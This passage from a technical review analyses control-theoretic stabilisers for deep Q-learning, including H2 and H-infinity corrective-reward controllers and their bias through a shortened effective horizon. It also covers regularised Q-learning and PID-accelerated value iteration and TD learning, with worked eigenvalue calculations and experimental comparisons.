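The program resets x_c to its starting value after every episode. In the CartPole runs, this made the correction u peak at the beginning of each episode, and the peaks were about as large as the Q-values.

### The fixed-structure controller

If learning is slow, constant gains should work about as well as the dynamic controller's more elaborate frequency response. The third design therefore keeps the H2 controller's rule, u = −k₁Q₁ − k₂Q₂ + k₃xₑ, and so has the same loss. But it chooses k₁, k₂ and k₃ once, by minimising the worst-case amplification over the whole uncertain range. It cannot beat the best dynamic controller on its own H-infinity criterion, because the search covers only rules of this form.

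The three designs divide the work differently:

| | H2 | Dynamic H-infinity | Fixed-structure H-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measures | Q₁, Q₂, running total of the error, two kernel entries | Q₁, Q₂, current error | Q₁, Q₂, running total of the error |
| Finds its gains | at every step | once, before learning | once, before learning |
| Needs in advance | cost weights | kernel range, limit on other uncertainty, frequency weights | the same |
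| Computes at each step | kernel entries, Riccati solution, u | internal states, u | running total, u |

### Results on three small tasks

Varga and colleagues tested the controllers on CartPole, Acrobot and Mountain Car, three standard simulated tasks from OpenAI Gym. In Acrobot, the agent swings up a double pendulum by applying a torque at the middle joint, and it loses 1 point per step until the tip reaches a given height. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car must rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. The agent again loses 1 point per step, and the episode ends after 200 steps if the car has not reached the top.

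Every agent used the same 2,500-neuron network, learning rate of 0.00005 and γ = 1 as in the kernel measurements. The scores below are from the end of 2,000 episodes, and the learning curves average 10 random seeds. Higher scores are better in every column.

| Method | CartPole | Acrobot | Mountain Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| H2 | 187.92 ± 2.47 | −146.44 ± 45.09 | −140.57 ± 5.07 |
| Fixed-structure H-infinity | 192.59 ± 7.13 | −99.93 ± 3.79 | −141.41 ± 8.38 |
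| Dynamic H-infinity | 199.37 ± 1.21 | −111.73 ± 13.17 | −134.45 ± 8.63 |
| Baseline | 197.56 ± 7.37 | −98.04 ± 8.58 | −135.79 ± 9.41 |

The dynamic H-infinity controller has the best average on CartPole and Mountain Car, and Varga and colleagues conclude that it outperforms the baseline on both. The margins are 1.8 and 1.3 points. The ± figures appear to be standard deviations over the ten seeds, and if so, one can estimate how large a gap chance alone would typically produce between two such averages (the standard error of the difference). Here is each controller's lead or deficit against the baseline, with the number of standard errors in brackets:

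| Method | CartPole | Acrobot | Mountain Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| H2 | −9.6 (3.9) | −48.4 (3.3) | −4.8 (1.4) |
| Fixed-structure H-infinity | −5.0 (1.5) | −1.9 (0.6) | −5.6 (1.4) |
| Dynamic H-infinity | +1.8 (0.8) | −13.7 (2.8) | +1.3 (0.3) |

Both leads are smaller than one standard error. The three gaps above two standard errors all favour the baseline.

The controller's better average and smaller spread on CartPole both come from one bad baseline run, which makes its lead look even weaker. No run can score above 200, so the baseline's average of 197.56 means that its ten runs lost about 24 points in total. The standard deviation of 7.37 is possible only if one run lost nearly all of those points and ended near 177, while the other nine were almost perfect. Ten more seeds might show that the baseline fails this way one time in ten, which would be a real advantage for the controller, or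 that this run was bad luck.

The H2 controller did worst overall. Varga and colleagues say that it got stuck in a local optimum on CartPole, and the small spread there suggests that all ten runs fell short by a similar amount. On Acrobot, they attribute the low average to one stuck seed, but the controller was also behind on the other nine runs. If those nine had matched the baseline's average of −98 and one run had lowered the overall average to −146, the standard deviation would be about 150. It was 45, which means the other nine runs averaged −132 at best.

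On CartPole, the fixed-structure controller also averaged below 195, the threshold for solving the task. On Acrobot, it nearly matched the baseline and had the smallest spread of any method, while the dynamic controller, supposedly the better of the two H-infinity designs, did 12 points worse. The ranking of the designs therefore changes from task to task, and the theory provides no basis for choosing between them.

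The evidence for faster learning is somewhat stronger. On CartPole, the dynamic controller improved fastest, followed by the fixed-structure one. On Mountain Car, the controlled agents reached their plateau sooner than the baseline, but all the agents began to improve at about the same time, because the car first has to reach the top by chance and the controllers do not affect exploration. Varga and colleagues show the speed-up in learning curves but do not count the episodes saved. They also used a very low learning rate. At such a rate, a correction as large as the Q-values can speed up learning, but raising the baseline's learning rate might do the same, and the experiments do not distinguish between these effects.

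### What the comparison leaves out

Varga and colleagues call their baseline double deep Q-learning, but the method they describe is target Q-learning. If the code matches that description, the results don't show how the controllers compare with Double DQN. The paper also doesn't report how often the baseline updated its target network.

The more serious gap is that the table has no row for plain Q-learning, without a controller, target network or replay. Varga and colleagues trained such a learner on CartPole to measure the kernel, but they report no score for it. Without that row, readers can't tell how much the controllers stabilised learning. Plain Q-learning might have diverged on all three tasks, or it might have scored about as well as the controllers. The model doesn't settle this, because the kernel values measured on CartPole fall on both sides of the border between stable and unstable.

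The published comparison changes the source of the targets and the order of the data at the same time, so testing a learner that receives its data in order and uses a target network but no controller would also have been useful.

The three tasks are also easy for this method because the reward is the same at practically every step (+1 or −1, depending on the task), and changes in the reward are what disturb the TD error in the two-state model. Each state consists of only two numbers for Mountain Car, four for CartPole and six for Acrobot, and there are two or three actions. Atari games have up to 18 actions, and the network has to work from screen images.

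### Later work

Varga and colleagues published their code, so the experiments should not be hard to repeat. But no independent group appears to have published a replication, and nobody appears to have tried the controllers on a larger task. Recent research on the same problem has not taken up the method. Neither St-Arnaud and colleagues' November 2026 review of earlier kernel analyses nor Chen and colleagues' survey of stabilising techniques mentions it.

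The one clear later use of this idea, by some of the same team, is in supervised learning, where the network learns from examples with fixed labels. *Controlled Descent Training* (Andersson, Varga and colleagues, 2023) adds a correction to the labels instead of the rewards. Its controller is a discrete-time H2 design whose state is the network's outputs on the entire training set. The program computes the kernel once, at the start, and solves for one gain matrix, which it uses throughout training.

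Suppose the network trains on a single example with an output of 0 and a label of 1, and an ordinary update removes 10% of the error. With the weights from the paper's experiments (1 on the squared error and 0.1 on the squared correction), the optimal gain is 1.94, so the network trains on a label of 2.94 and the update removes 29% of the error. If the learning rate is instead so high that each ordinary update multiplies the error by −1.5, the same calculation gives a label of 0.41, and the error almost vanishes in one step. For a single example, the correction has the same effect as choosing a better learning rate. With many examples, the gain matrix also accounts for how an update on one example moves the outputs for the others.

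Controlled training was tested on predicting house prices, with 357 houses to train on, three network shapes, and ten runs per setting. At every learning rate where both methods converged, it had a lower error on held-out houses than plain gradient descent throughout training. It also converged at learning rates where plain gradient descent diverged. At the highest rate, 1.0, the smallest network stayed finite under control, but its predictions ended further from the true prices than they started, because the kernel had changed too much for the gains computed at the start of training.

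A second test trained AlexNet, an image-recognition network, on a sample of 256 photographs of cats and dogs. Control again made training robust to higher learning rates, but both methods overfitted, and at one learning rate the controlled network overfitted sooner. Andersson and colleagues attribute the earlier overfitting to faster training and recommend combining the method with regularisation, which limits overfitting.

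These supervised-learning results are cleaner than the ones for Q-learning, but the problem is also easier. Labels stay fixed when the weights change, so plain gradient descent already converges if the learning rate is low enough and the kernel stays close to constant. In the one-weight Q-learning example, the updates don't converge however low the learning rate is. A controller can make supervised training faster and less sensitive to its settings.

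## What corrective rewards cost

Varga and colleagues write that their controllers help convergence "at the cost of biasing the true Q-values", but they don't calculate how large the bias is. The calculations that follow, which are not in their paper, work it out from its equations and assumptions.

### A shorter horizon

Take a controller with constant gains k₁ and k₂, and leave out the running total for now. The quantity that drives each update is then

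r + (γ − k₂)Q₂ − (1 + k₁)Q₁

Dividing by 1 + k₁ gives

r/(1 + k₁) + [(γ − k₂)/(1 + k₁)]Q₂ − Q₁

This is an ordinary TD error for a different problem. The rewards are smaller by a factor of 1 + k₁, and the number multiplying Q₂ is the effective discount factor:

γₑ = (γ − k₂)/(1 + k₁)

Multiplying the learning rate by 1 + k₁ offsets the division. A controller with constant gains is therefore plain Q-learning with a different discount factor, rescaled rewards and a different learning rate. The two learners make identical changes to the weights for any network and any mixture of data.

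Suppose the reward is 1 at every step forever and γ = 0.99, so the true value is 100. The learned value settles at 1/(1 − γ + k₁ + k₂), and even small gains reduce it a lot:

| k₁ and k₂ | Effective discount factor | Planning horizon | Learned value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 100 steps | 100 |
| 0.01 each | 0.970 | 34 steps | 33.3 |
| 0.05 each | 0.895 | 9.5 steps | 9.1 |
| 0.2 each | 0.658 | 2.9 steps | 2.4 |

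The H2 controller recomputes its gains at every step, so each transition gets its own effective discount factor and its own reward scale. The learned values of two actions in the same state may therefore reflect different horizons.

### The design model and the loss disagree

In the design model, the correction u changes only Q₁, but when u is added to the loss it changes the weights, so it also changes Q₂, at a rate of Θ₂u.

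In the CartPole case with Θ₁ = 300 and Θ₂ = 360, the simple controller u = Kδ stabilises the design model for any K above 0.2. But adding Kδ to the TD error inside the loss multiplies every update by 1 + K. The error then changes at a rate of 60(1 + K)δ, so the controller makes the error grow faster.

For general constant gains, let v be the bracket r + (γ − k₂)Q₂ − (1 + k₁)Q₁. Each update moves Q₁ at a rate of Θ₁v and Q₂ at a rate of Θ₂v, so

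dv/dt = [(γ − k₂)Θ₂ − (1 + k₁)Θ₁]v

If Θ₂ and 1 + k₁ are positive, v shrinks only when γₑ is below Θ₁/Θ₂. This is the condition for plain Q-learning with γₑ in place of γ, because the two learners are the same. To cover the whole measured range on CartPole, γₑ must therefore be below 0.83, the same limit as for γ. That limit corresponds to a horizon of about six steps in a task that lasts up to 200.

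The one-weight example has Θ₁ = 1 and Θ₂ = 2 for the step out of state 1, so γₑ must be below 0.5. Gains of 0.33 each are enough at γ = 0.99, and w then goes to the correct value, 0. All the rewards are 0, so shortening the horizon does no harm. The example can therefore show that a remedy stabilises learning, but not what harm the remedy could do in other problems.

Gains that stabilise the design model can still destabilise the real update. For example, with k₁ = 1, k₂ = −1.1, γ = 1 and Θ₁ = Θ₂ = 300, the matrix in the design model has rows (−600, 630) and (−300, 300). Its eigenvalues are about −34 and −266, so the model is stable. In the real update, γₑ is 2.1/2 = 1.05 and v grows at a rate of 30. At the learning rate of 0.00005 that Varga and colleagues used, v doubles every 462 updates, whereas the error would have stayed constant without the controller.

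The design model can also be unstable when the real update is stable. With γ = 1, Θ₁ = 300 and Θ₂ = 360, the gains k₁ = 0 and k₂ = 0.2 lower the discount factor to 0.8, and v decays at a rate of 12 in the real update. The design model has an eigenvalue of +180, so a designer relying on it would reject these gains.

For any positive kernel entries, the determinant in the design model is −Θ₁Θ₂(k₂ + γk₁), so stability there requires k₂ < −γk₁. By the formula for γₑ, this condition makes γₑ larger than γ. Gains that pass the design model's test therefore lengthen the horizon. They can pass the real test only if Θ₁ > γΘ₂, in which case the error was already shrinking without a controller.

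### The running total

The controllers that use a running total of the error were meant to remove steady errors. If the learner and the total both settle, the TD error must be zero, because otherwise the total would keep changing. The total then settles at the value that cancels −k₁Q₁ − k₂Q₂, which removes the bias.

Whether the learner does settle depends on the sign of k₃. Now let v include the term k₃xₑ. The TD error changes because both Q-values move, and v changes because of the Q-values and the total:

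dδ/dt = −(Θ₁ − γΘ₂)v

dv/dt = −[(1 + k₁)Θ₁ − (γ − k₂)Θ₂]v + k₃δ

The two-by-two test gives two conditions, γₑ < Θ₁/Θ₂, as above, and k₃(Θ₁ − γΘ₂) > 0.

When δ is positive, the total grows, and with a positive k₃ this growth pushes Q₁ up. Raising Q₁ closes the gap if the estimate moves faster than the discounted target, but widens it if the target moves faster. So k₃ must be positive in the first case and negative in the second.

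According to the CartPole measurements, Θ₁ − γΘ₂ can fall anywhere between −0.2Θ₁ and +0.2Θ₁ at γ = 1, so no constant k₃ has the right sign for the whole range. For example, k₁ = k₂ = 0.1 gives γₑ = 0.818, and learning is then stable across the range if k₃ = 0. Setting k₃ = 1 removes the bias when Θ₁ = 300 and Θ₂ = 240, but if Θ₂ is 360 instead, the error grows, doubling about every 2,600 updates.

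The design model doesn't show this problem, because it treats the next value in the tracking error as an outside command. Varga and colleagues say that Q₁ converges to the target if the target is frozen, but their program doesn't freeze it. With the signs as printed in their equations, the design model is stable only if k₃ is negative and k₂ < −γk₁. When the kernel entries are positive and k₃ is nonzero, no constant gains can meet both these conditions and the two conditions for the real update at the same kernel values.

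### What the mismatch does not prove

None of this proves that the published runs were unstable. The stability calculations share the limits of the two-state model, which repeats one transition forever with a fixed kernel. In a real run, updates at other transitions can pull the values back. Resetting the dynamic controller's internal states also limits how much an error can grow. On CartPole these resets come at least every 200 updates, and an error that needs 2,600 updates to double grows by only about 5% in that time.

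The dynamic H-infinity controller doesn't have constant gains either. If it is stable, it settles to a constant-gain rule when its inputs change slowly, and the formula for γₑ then applies with a further rescaling of the reward. The formula doesn't apply at the start of each episode, when the controller has not yet settled and its correction is largest.

The calculations do undermine the guarantee by Varga and colleagues that an H-infinity controller designed before learning will stabilise it for every combination of kernel values in the range. That guarantee holds for the design model, in which u does not change the next value. The paper doesn't list the actual gains, but the published code could be run with them to check whether γₑ and k₃ meet the conditions for the real update.

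### The Q-values on CartPole

Varga and colleagues put the true value for an optimal CartPole agent at 200, the maximum reward per episode. Their baseline's Q-values converged to about 295. Under H-infinity control, the Q-values settled much lower than one would expect from tabular Q-learning.

A fair comparison needs a lower figure than 200. An agent that balances the pole for a full episode has 200 points still to come at the first step but only 1 at the last, and the network's input doesn't include the time step. Averaged over the episode, the reward still to come is 100.5. Compared with 100.5 instead of 200, the baseline's overestimate is larger, and some of the controlled learner's shortfall is not an error.

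Varga and colleagues attribute the bias to two sources. The first is smoothing. Q₁ and Q₂ were very close, which they take as a sign that the network varies smoothly, and they add that the controller smooths further by integrating the tracking error. The second is u, which acts as a changing bias in the loss.

Smoothing is the weaker explanation. The correct values of Q₁ and Q₂ differ by only 1 on this task, so learned values that are close together are little evidence of smoothing. There is also no reason to expect averaging neighbouring values to lower all of them, and the baseline, which used the same network, learned values that were too high.

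The correction u is a more direct cause. When Q₁ and Q₂ are equal and the loss is near zero, as Varga and colleagues found late in training, 1 + u must be close to 0, so the controller cancels the environment's reward of 1. With constant gains, this happens at a Q-value of 1/(k₁ + k₂), which is 20 if the gains sum to 0.05. At the start of each episode, u was about as large as the Q-values, so the real reward was a small part of what the network trained on.

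Despite these errors, the baseline and the dynamic controller both finished with scores close to the maximum of 200.

### When a wrong value still picks the right action

Dividing every reward by 1 + k₁ does no harm in principle, because it shrinks all the values by the same factor and the agent only needs the best action to have the highest value. van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019), in *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on a chain of 50 states with a reward at each end. Making the rewards 100 times larger changed performance very little, and so did adding 100 to all the values. However, they used a linear approximator and warn that scaling can matter with the optimisers used for deep networks.

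Shortening the horizon can change which choice ranks highest. Suppose the agent can take a reward of 1 now or wait for a reward of 2. At γ = 0.99, waiting is better for delays of up to 68 steps. With gains of 0.05 each, γₑ = 0.895 and waiting is better only for delays of up to 6 steps. For delays of 7 to 68 steps, the learner therefore converges to the wrong choice, taking the smaller reward.

Van Seijen and colleagues built small tasks to show that the best discount factor depends on the problem. They scored each policy by its total undiscounted reward over 12 steps. Where the agent had to accept a small penalty to reach a large reward later, low discount factors produced poor policies. In another task, they produced better policies than high ones, which led the agent to take a long route that didn't fit into 12 steps. In a third, where wind could blow the agent into a penalty, an intermediate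 value was best.

Even when the ranking of actions is preserved, the learner may not be able to learn it. In the 50-state chain, moving left is the best action in every state at every discount factor, and a tabular learner always learned this. With features that spanned several neighbouring states, performance collapsed when the discount factor fell below a threshold, and wider features raised that threshold. Those features could represent the true values exactly, so the failure came from the learning process. Van Seijen and colleagues attribute it to the uneven gaps between the values of the best and second-best actions across the chain. At γ = 0.99, a reward 50 steps away keeps 61% of its value. At γ = 0.83, it keeps about 0.01%, and the learner must fit the resulting tiny gap with the same weights that fit the large gaps near the exit.

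A short horizon matters less in CartPole, where a few wrong pushes can topple the pole within about ten steps, than in Mountain Car, where even a good run takes well over 100 steps. With a reward of −1 per step and γₑ = 0.83, every state far from the goal has a value of about −6. Being 99 steps away instead of 100 improves the value by roughly 0.00000001, which is too little for a network trained in the usual way to learn. Yet the controlled agents came within about 6 points of the baseline on Mountain Car, so their horizon was probably much longer than six steps. That would mean a discount factor low enough to be safe over the CartPole range was not what kept learning stable in those runs.

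### Lowering the discount factor on purpose

Lim, Kim and Lee (2022) make the same trade explicitly and more simply in *Regularized Q-learning*, subtracting ηQ(s,a) from the TD error for a constant η. This is the controller with k₁ = η and k₂ = 0, so γₑ = γ/(1 + η). They prove that with linear features, the weights converge if η is large enough, the learning rate shrinks suitably and the features are non-negative and orthogonal. They model the learner as a switched system, an approach from control theory, and choose η so that the same measure of error shrinks regardless of which actions are currently best.

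In their experiments, η = 2 stabilised both the one-weight example and Baird's. On the one-weight example, it also converged faster than the three alternatives they tested. At γ = 0.99, it gives an effective discount factor of 0.33, a horizon of one and a half steps.

They also prove a bound on the resulting error. If the features can represent Q\* exactly, as a table can, then with η = 2, γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, the bound is 99.5, while no true value can exceed 100. The error reaches this bound when the reward is 1 at every step. The true value is then 100, but the learned value is 1/2.01, or about 0.5.

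One of their demonstrations comes close to this case. It has two states, two actions, a reward of 1 at every step and γ = 0.99, and they set η = 2.25 to satisfy the theorem. The features can represent the true value of 100 exactly. The weights converge, as the theorem guarantees, but to values of 1/2.26, or about 0.44. Both actions have the same true value everywhere, so the error doesn't affect any decision, but the example shows that weights can converge to values that are far from correct.

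A penalty doesn't guarantee convergence at every learning rate. *A Switching System Theory of Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* gives an example in which regularised Q-learning diverges from every nonzero starting point, although the matching form of value iteration converges. Overshooting can cause this. For a single state that leads back to itself, with a learning rate of 1 and γ = 0.99, plain Q-learning multiplies the error by 0.99 at each update. Adding a penalty with η = 2 changes this factor to 1 − 2.01 = −1.01, so the error grows. Any controller with a large k₁ carries the same risk, because 1 + k₁ multiplies the learning rate.

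Yang, Lim and Lee (2026), in *Periodic Regularized Q-Learning*, penalise the size of the weights and hold the target fixed for a period, and they give counterexamples in which learning fails if either part is missing. For features of limited size, they show that a penalty strength above 2 guarantees a unique solution. That can be a very strong penalty. For a table with four equally visited entries, a reward of 1 at every step and γ = 0.99, it lowers the learned value from 100 to about 0.12. A table needs no penalty, so a weaker one would often be enough, but the theorem doesn't show how to find it.

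### When a lower discount factor helps

A shorter horizon can also improve the policy, mainly when data are scarce. *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (Amit, Meir and Ciosek, 2020) proves a version of the equivalence above for learners that evaluate a fixed policy. Once the rewards and learning rate are rescaled, training with a lower discount factor gives the same sequence of weights as training with the original one plus a penalty on squared values. For the controller, k₁ = 0.1 lowers γ from 0.99 to 0.9 and divides the rewards by 1.1.

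On 1,000 random four-by-four grids, a lower discount factor gave more accurate values when the learner had few samples, even though accuracy was measured against the true values at γ = 0.99. It helped more when the data covered the states evenly, because the penalty it imposes acts only on states in the data and has little effect on rarely visited ones. In the deadly triad, however, the values that diverge often belong to states missing from the data, which the penalty cannot affect directly.

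Amit and colleagues trained a deep actor-critic method on simulated robots with up to 200,000 steps of experience, using 20 random seeds per setting. A discount factor of about 0.99 was best with 200,000 steps, and lower values were generally better with fewer steps, but the results varied a great deal between robots. *On overfitting and asymptotic bias in batch reinforcement learning with partial observability* (2017) reports the same pattern for small fixed datasets. A low training discount factor is better with few data points and a high one is better with many, because more data averages out the noise but does not remove the bias from a low discount factor.

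These findings make the controllers' scores harder to interpret. A controller that does about as well as the baseline might do so partly because of the shorter horizon, and the experiments included no baseline with γ below 1 to test this.

Another option is to accept the drawbacks of corrective rewards only early in training. *How to Discount Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) proposes starting deep Q-learning with a low discount factor and raising it to its final value during training, and reports that this can improve learning. A controller's gains could similarly be lowered to zero. This fits the evidence that deep Q-learning is most fragile at the start, but the protection ends when the gains reach zero. If the kernel still has Θ₂ above Θ₁ at that point, the error can start growing again.

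### Computation, data and networks

Ordinary Q-learning already computes the gradient of Q₁. At each step, the H2 controller must also run a second backward pass for the gradient of Q₂, compute two inner products over all the weights and solve a small Riccati equation. Varga and colleagues call this computationally intensive, and the H-infinity controllers avoid it.

Giving up random replay may be a bigger drawback than the extra arithmetic, because unless the program replays whole episodes, it uses each transition only once. This hardly matters in a simulator, but it could be the biggest drawback on a real robot, where each attempt takes time.

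The method also restricts its user to the wide, shallow networks that the kernel theory assumes. Varga and colleagues add that the kernel's size depends on the network's structure and the magnitude of its inputs. In a two-layer ReLU network without bias terms, doubling the inputs quadruples the kernel entries. Anyone who changes the network's width or rescales the sensor readings therefore has to estimate the range again and redesign the controller, whereas a lower discount factor is one number that works with any network.

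## PID controllers acting on the Bellman residual

The controllers of Varga and colleagues change the values on which the learner settles because they feed back the Q-values themselves. A controller can instead feed back a signal that is zero at the correct values. Farahmand and Ghavamzadeh (2021), in *PID Accelerated Value Iteration Algorithm*, built such a controller for tabular value iteration, using the Bellman residual as the error signal. They wanted speed more than stability, because tabular value iteration always converges, but slowly when the horizon is long.

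### Value iteration as a proportional controller

Let V be a table with the value of each state under a fixed policy, and let TV be the right-hand side of the Bellman equation for that policy, the reward plus the discounted average next value. The Bellman residual is TV − V. A sweep of value iteration replaces V with TV, which is the same as

V ← V + 1 × (TV − V)

In control terms, the plant is a table that adds up whatever input it receives, and the controller's input is the residual times a gain of 1. PID control adds two more terms:

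z ← βz + (1−β)(TV − V)

V_new = V + κp(TV − V) + κI z + κd(V − V_old)

V_old is the table from one sweep earlier, and z holds a running average of past residuals for each state. The gains κp, κI and κd set the strength of the three corrections. Setting κp = 1 and the other two to 0 gives value iteration.

Take a single state that leads back to itself and pays 1 per step, with γ = 0.99. Its true value is 100. Starting from 0, value iteration adds 1, then 0.99, then 0.9801, and so on. The steps are all in the same direction and nearly equal, so a controller can safely take larger ones:

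- The proportional term scales the present residual. At κp = 1.5, the error shrinks by a factor of 0.985 per sweep instead of 0.99.
- The derivative term repeats part of the last change. At κd = 0.5, the steps build up to about twice their normal size, and the factor becomes 0.980.
- The integral term adds the average of recent residuals, over roughly 20 sweeps at β = 0.95. Older residuals are larger, so the push is stronger than the present residual alone would give. At κI = 0.75, the factor is 0.976.

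The gains on these terms can speed up convergence or destroy it, but they don't change the fixed point. At the true values the residual is 0, the average z decays to 0, and V equals V_old, so all three corrections vanish. Conversely, if V and z have both stopped changing, z equals the residual and the update reduces to (κp + κI)(TV − V) = 0, so the residual must be 0 unless κp and κI cancel exactly. By contrast, gains of 0.05 on each of the two Q-values moved the fixed point from the true value of 100 to 9.1.

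### Two states that take turns

Suppose two states always lead to each other and γ = 0.99. The transition matrix has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), and its eigenvalues are 1 and −1. The eigenvalue 1 belongs to errors that are equal in both states, and −1 to errors that are equal and opposite. With proportional control alone, a sweep multiplies the error pattern with eigenvalue λ by

1 − κp(1 − γλ)

This factor is 1 − 0.01κp for equal errors and 1 − 1.99κp for opposite ones. Raising κp shrinks equal errors faster, but opposite errors grow once κp exceeds 2/1.99, or about 1.005, because their factor falls below −1. At κp = 1.2, each sweep multiplies opposite errors by −1.39, so an error of 1 grows to more than 26 in ten sweeps. At κp = 1, both factors have size 0.99, and changing κp in either direction makes one of them larger, so proportional control cannot speed up this example.

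With a derivative term, each error depends on the previous two, and the factors are the two solutions μ of

μ² − (1 + κd − κp(1 − γλ))μ + κd = 0

Farahmand and Ghavamzadeh derive gains for the case where all the eigenvalues λ are real:

κp = 2/(1 + √(1−γ²)) and κd = (1 − √(1−γ²))/(1 + √(1−γ²))

At γ = 0.99 these are 1.753 and 0.753. Putting them into the equation simplifies its solutions to

μ = √κd (λ ± √(λ²−1))

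For any real λ between −1 and 1, the bracket is a complex number of magnitude 1, so every error pattern eventually shrinks at the same rate, √κd = 0.868 per sweep.

At that rate, a hundredfold reduction would take 33 sweeps. The two-state example needs somewhat more, because at λ = 1 and λ = −1 the two solutions coincide, and the error then follows 0.868ᵏ times a factor that grows in proportion to k. Starting from an error of 1 with V_old = V, the sizes of the errors are:

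| Sweep | Value iteration | PD control, equal errors | PD control, opposite errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 2.49 |
| 7 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 5.21 |
| 20 | 0.82 | 0.21 | 2.24 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.006 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 |

With the controller, equal errors fall below 1% after 47 sweeps and opposite errors after 67, compared with 459 for value iteration. But the opposite errors first grow fivefold, and after 20 sweeps they are larger than they would be without the controller.

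Derivative control is also known as momentum. Vineet Goyal and Julien Grand-Clément arrived at the same update and gains by adapting the momentum method from gradient descent.

### The same gains can diverge

The eigenvalues are certain to be real only if the process is reversible, meaning that in the long run it moves from any state to any other as often as it moves back. Farahmand and Ghavamzadeh think that few reinforcement learning problems involve reversible processes.

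The result already fails for a one-way cycle of three states. The cycle's transition matrix has eigenvalues 1 and −0.5 ± 0.87i, and for the complex pair the bracket above has a magnitude of up to 2.30. With gains of 1.753 and 0.753, the error grows by a factor of 1.99 per sweep, whereas value iteration multiplies it by 0.99.

Farahmand and Ghavamzadeh saw such divergence in their tests. On a chain walk, in which an agent moves left or right among 50 states with some chance of slipping, these gains caused divergence for a fixed policy at every γ from 0.86 upwards. On random 50-state problems known as Garnets, they often caused divergence from γ = 0.85 upwards when each action could lead to only three states. With more possible next states, the eigenvalues lie closer to the real line. With 30 or 40 possible next states, the gains sped up learning at γ = 0.98 but were unstable at γ = 0.99.

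Milder gains did better on the chain walk. For a policy that always takes the same action, an integral gain of −0.4 reduced the error after 500 sweeps from about 10⁻³ to about 10⁻⁷. The derivative gain hardly helped, and the iteration became unstable when it reached about 0.28. When the agent had to find the best policy, positive integral gains helped, and a derivative gain of 0.4 helped a lot.

The eigenvalue formula suggests why the integral gain changed sign. An integral gain of −0.4 slows the decay of an error shared by all states, from a factor of 0.990 to 0.9945 per sweep, whereas a gain of 0.75 speeds it up to 0.976. The chain walk gives a reward of +1 at one state and −1 at another, and a policy that always moves the same way enters both equally often. Its values average to zero, so a table that starts at zero never has a shared error. The best policy enters the +1 state more often,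 which makes the values positive and the shared error large. If this is right, the negative gain's improvement of a thousandfold or more depended on rewards that cancel out, and with a different reward the same gain could have slowed learning.

### Adapting the gains

Since good gains depend on the problem, Farahmand and Ghavamzadeh adjust them during the computation. They start with the gains that give ordinary value iteration, which are 1 for the proportional term and 0 for the integral and derivative terms. After each sweep they divide the squared size of the residual by its squared size one sweep earlier, and move each gain slightly in the direction that lowers this ratio. The ratio approximates the square of the convergence factor, so lowering it speeds up convergence. Using the residual alone would not work well, because it shrinks so quickly that the gains would soon stop moving.

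The rule for κp is intuitive. If the residual keeps its sign from one sweep to the next, the corrections are too small and κp should rise. If the sign alternates, they are too large and κp should fall. (The paper's commentary has these directions reversed, but its formula gives them this way round.)

On Garnet problems with 50 states, four actions and γ = 0.99, averaged over 100 runs, adapting the gains sped up the evaluation of a fixed policy at every step size tested, from 0.001 to 0.1. It also helped find the best policy, except at 0.1, where the method failed to converge. Adaptation still leaves one step size to choose, instead of three gains, and has no stability guarantee.

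### Learning from samples

Bedaywi, Rakhsha and Farahmand (2024), in *PID Accelerated Temporal Difference Algorithms*, replaced the residual with the TD error δ of one sampled transition. Their PID TD learning stores three numbers for each state and updates them together, with learning rate α:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[κp δ + κI(βz(s) + (1−β)δ) + κd(V(s) − V′(s))]

z(s) ← z(s) + α[βz(s) + (1−β)δ − z(s)]

V′(s) ← V′(s) + α[V(s) − V′(s)]

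V′ replaces V_old because one sampled update changes V very little, so the difference between successive values would be tiny. V′ is a slowly updated moving average of V, and the gap between them measures the recent trend. PID Q-learning is the same algorithm with Q(s,a) in place of V(s), and with δ computed from the highest Q-value in the next state.

PID TD learning converges under a weaker condition than PID planning. One sweep of the PID update multiplies the errors in V, z and V_old by a matrix, and planning converges when every eigenvalue μ of that matrix has size below 1. A sampled update goes only a fraction α of the way, so on average it multiplies the error component for μ by 1 + α(μ − 1). For small α, this factor has size below 1 exactly when the real part of μ is below 1. Bedaywi and colleagues proved that if this holds for every μ, PID TD learning converges to the true values,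 provided that the learning rate shrinks suitably and the learner updates every state often and evenly enough.

For the two alternating states with κp = 1.2, the eigenvalue that makes planning diverge is −1.39. The sampled update multiplies the error by 1 − 2.39α, which shrinks it for every α below 0.84 because the small steps prevent the overshoot. Small steps also stabilise the three-state cycle, where the gains of 1.753 and 0.753 nearly doubled the error at each sweep. There, μ is −0.73 ± 1.85i, and the average update is stable for α below about 0.54.

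With the same gains, PID TD learning diverges at any learning rate on a one-way cycle of eight states, because the gains produce an eigenvalue with a real part of 1.008. It also diverges on longer cycles, while plain TD learning converges on all of them.

Bedaywi and colleagues also bounded the error over time for a version that updates all states at once. One part of the bound comes from the starting error and shrinks faster under well-chosen gains. The other part comes from random rewards and transitions and shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of updates, with or without a controller. The controller therefore helps mainly early in training and in nearly deterministic problems. Larger gains also amplify the noise. At κp = 1.753, the random part of each correction has about three times its usual variance.

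### Experiments with PID TD learning and PID Q-learning

Bedaywi and colleagues tested three kinds of small problem, each with a table:

| Problem | States and actions | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Chain Walk | 50 states in a circle, 2 actions | A move succeeds 70% of the time, and the rewards are +1 at one state and −1 at another |
| Cliff Walk | 6 × 6 grid, 4 actions | The agent stays for ever at the goal (20 per step) or in a cliff square (−8 to −32 per step) once it gets there |
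| Garnet | 50 states, 3 actions | Each action leads to one of 5 random states, and 10 states pay a reward |

Bedaywi and colleagues found that with fixed gains and γ = 0.99, PID TD learning was far faster than TD learning on Cliff Walk but only slightly faster on Chain Walk. With adapted gains and γ = 0.999, it was again much faster on Cliff Walk, and PID Q-learning was faster than Q-learning on Chain Walk. On 80 random Garnet problems at γ = 0.99, with 80 runs each, the PID versions beat TD learning and Q-learning on average. The experiments measured the error in the values, not the quality of the resulting policy, and drew the starting state of each transition at random instead of letting an agent explore.

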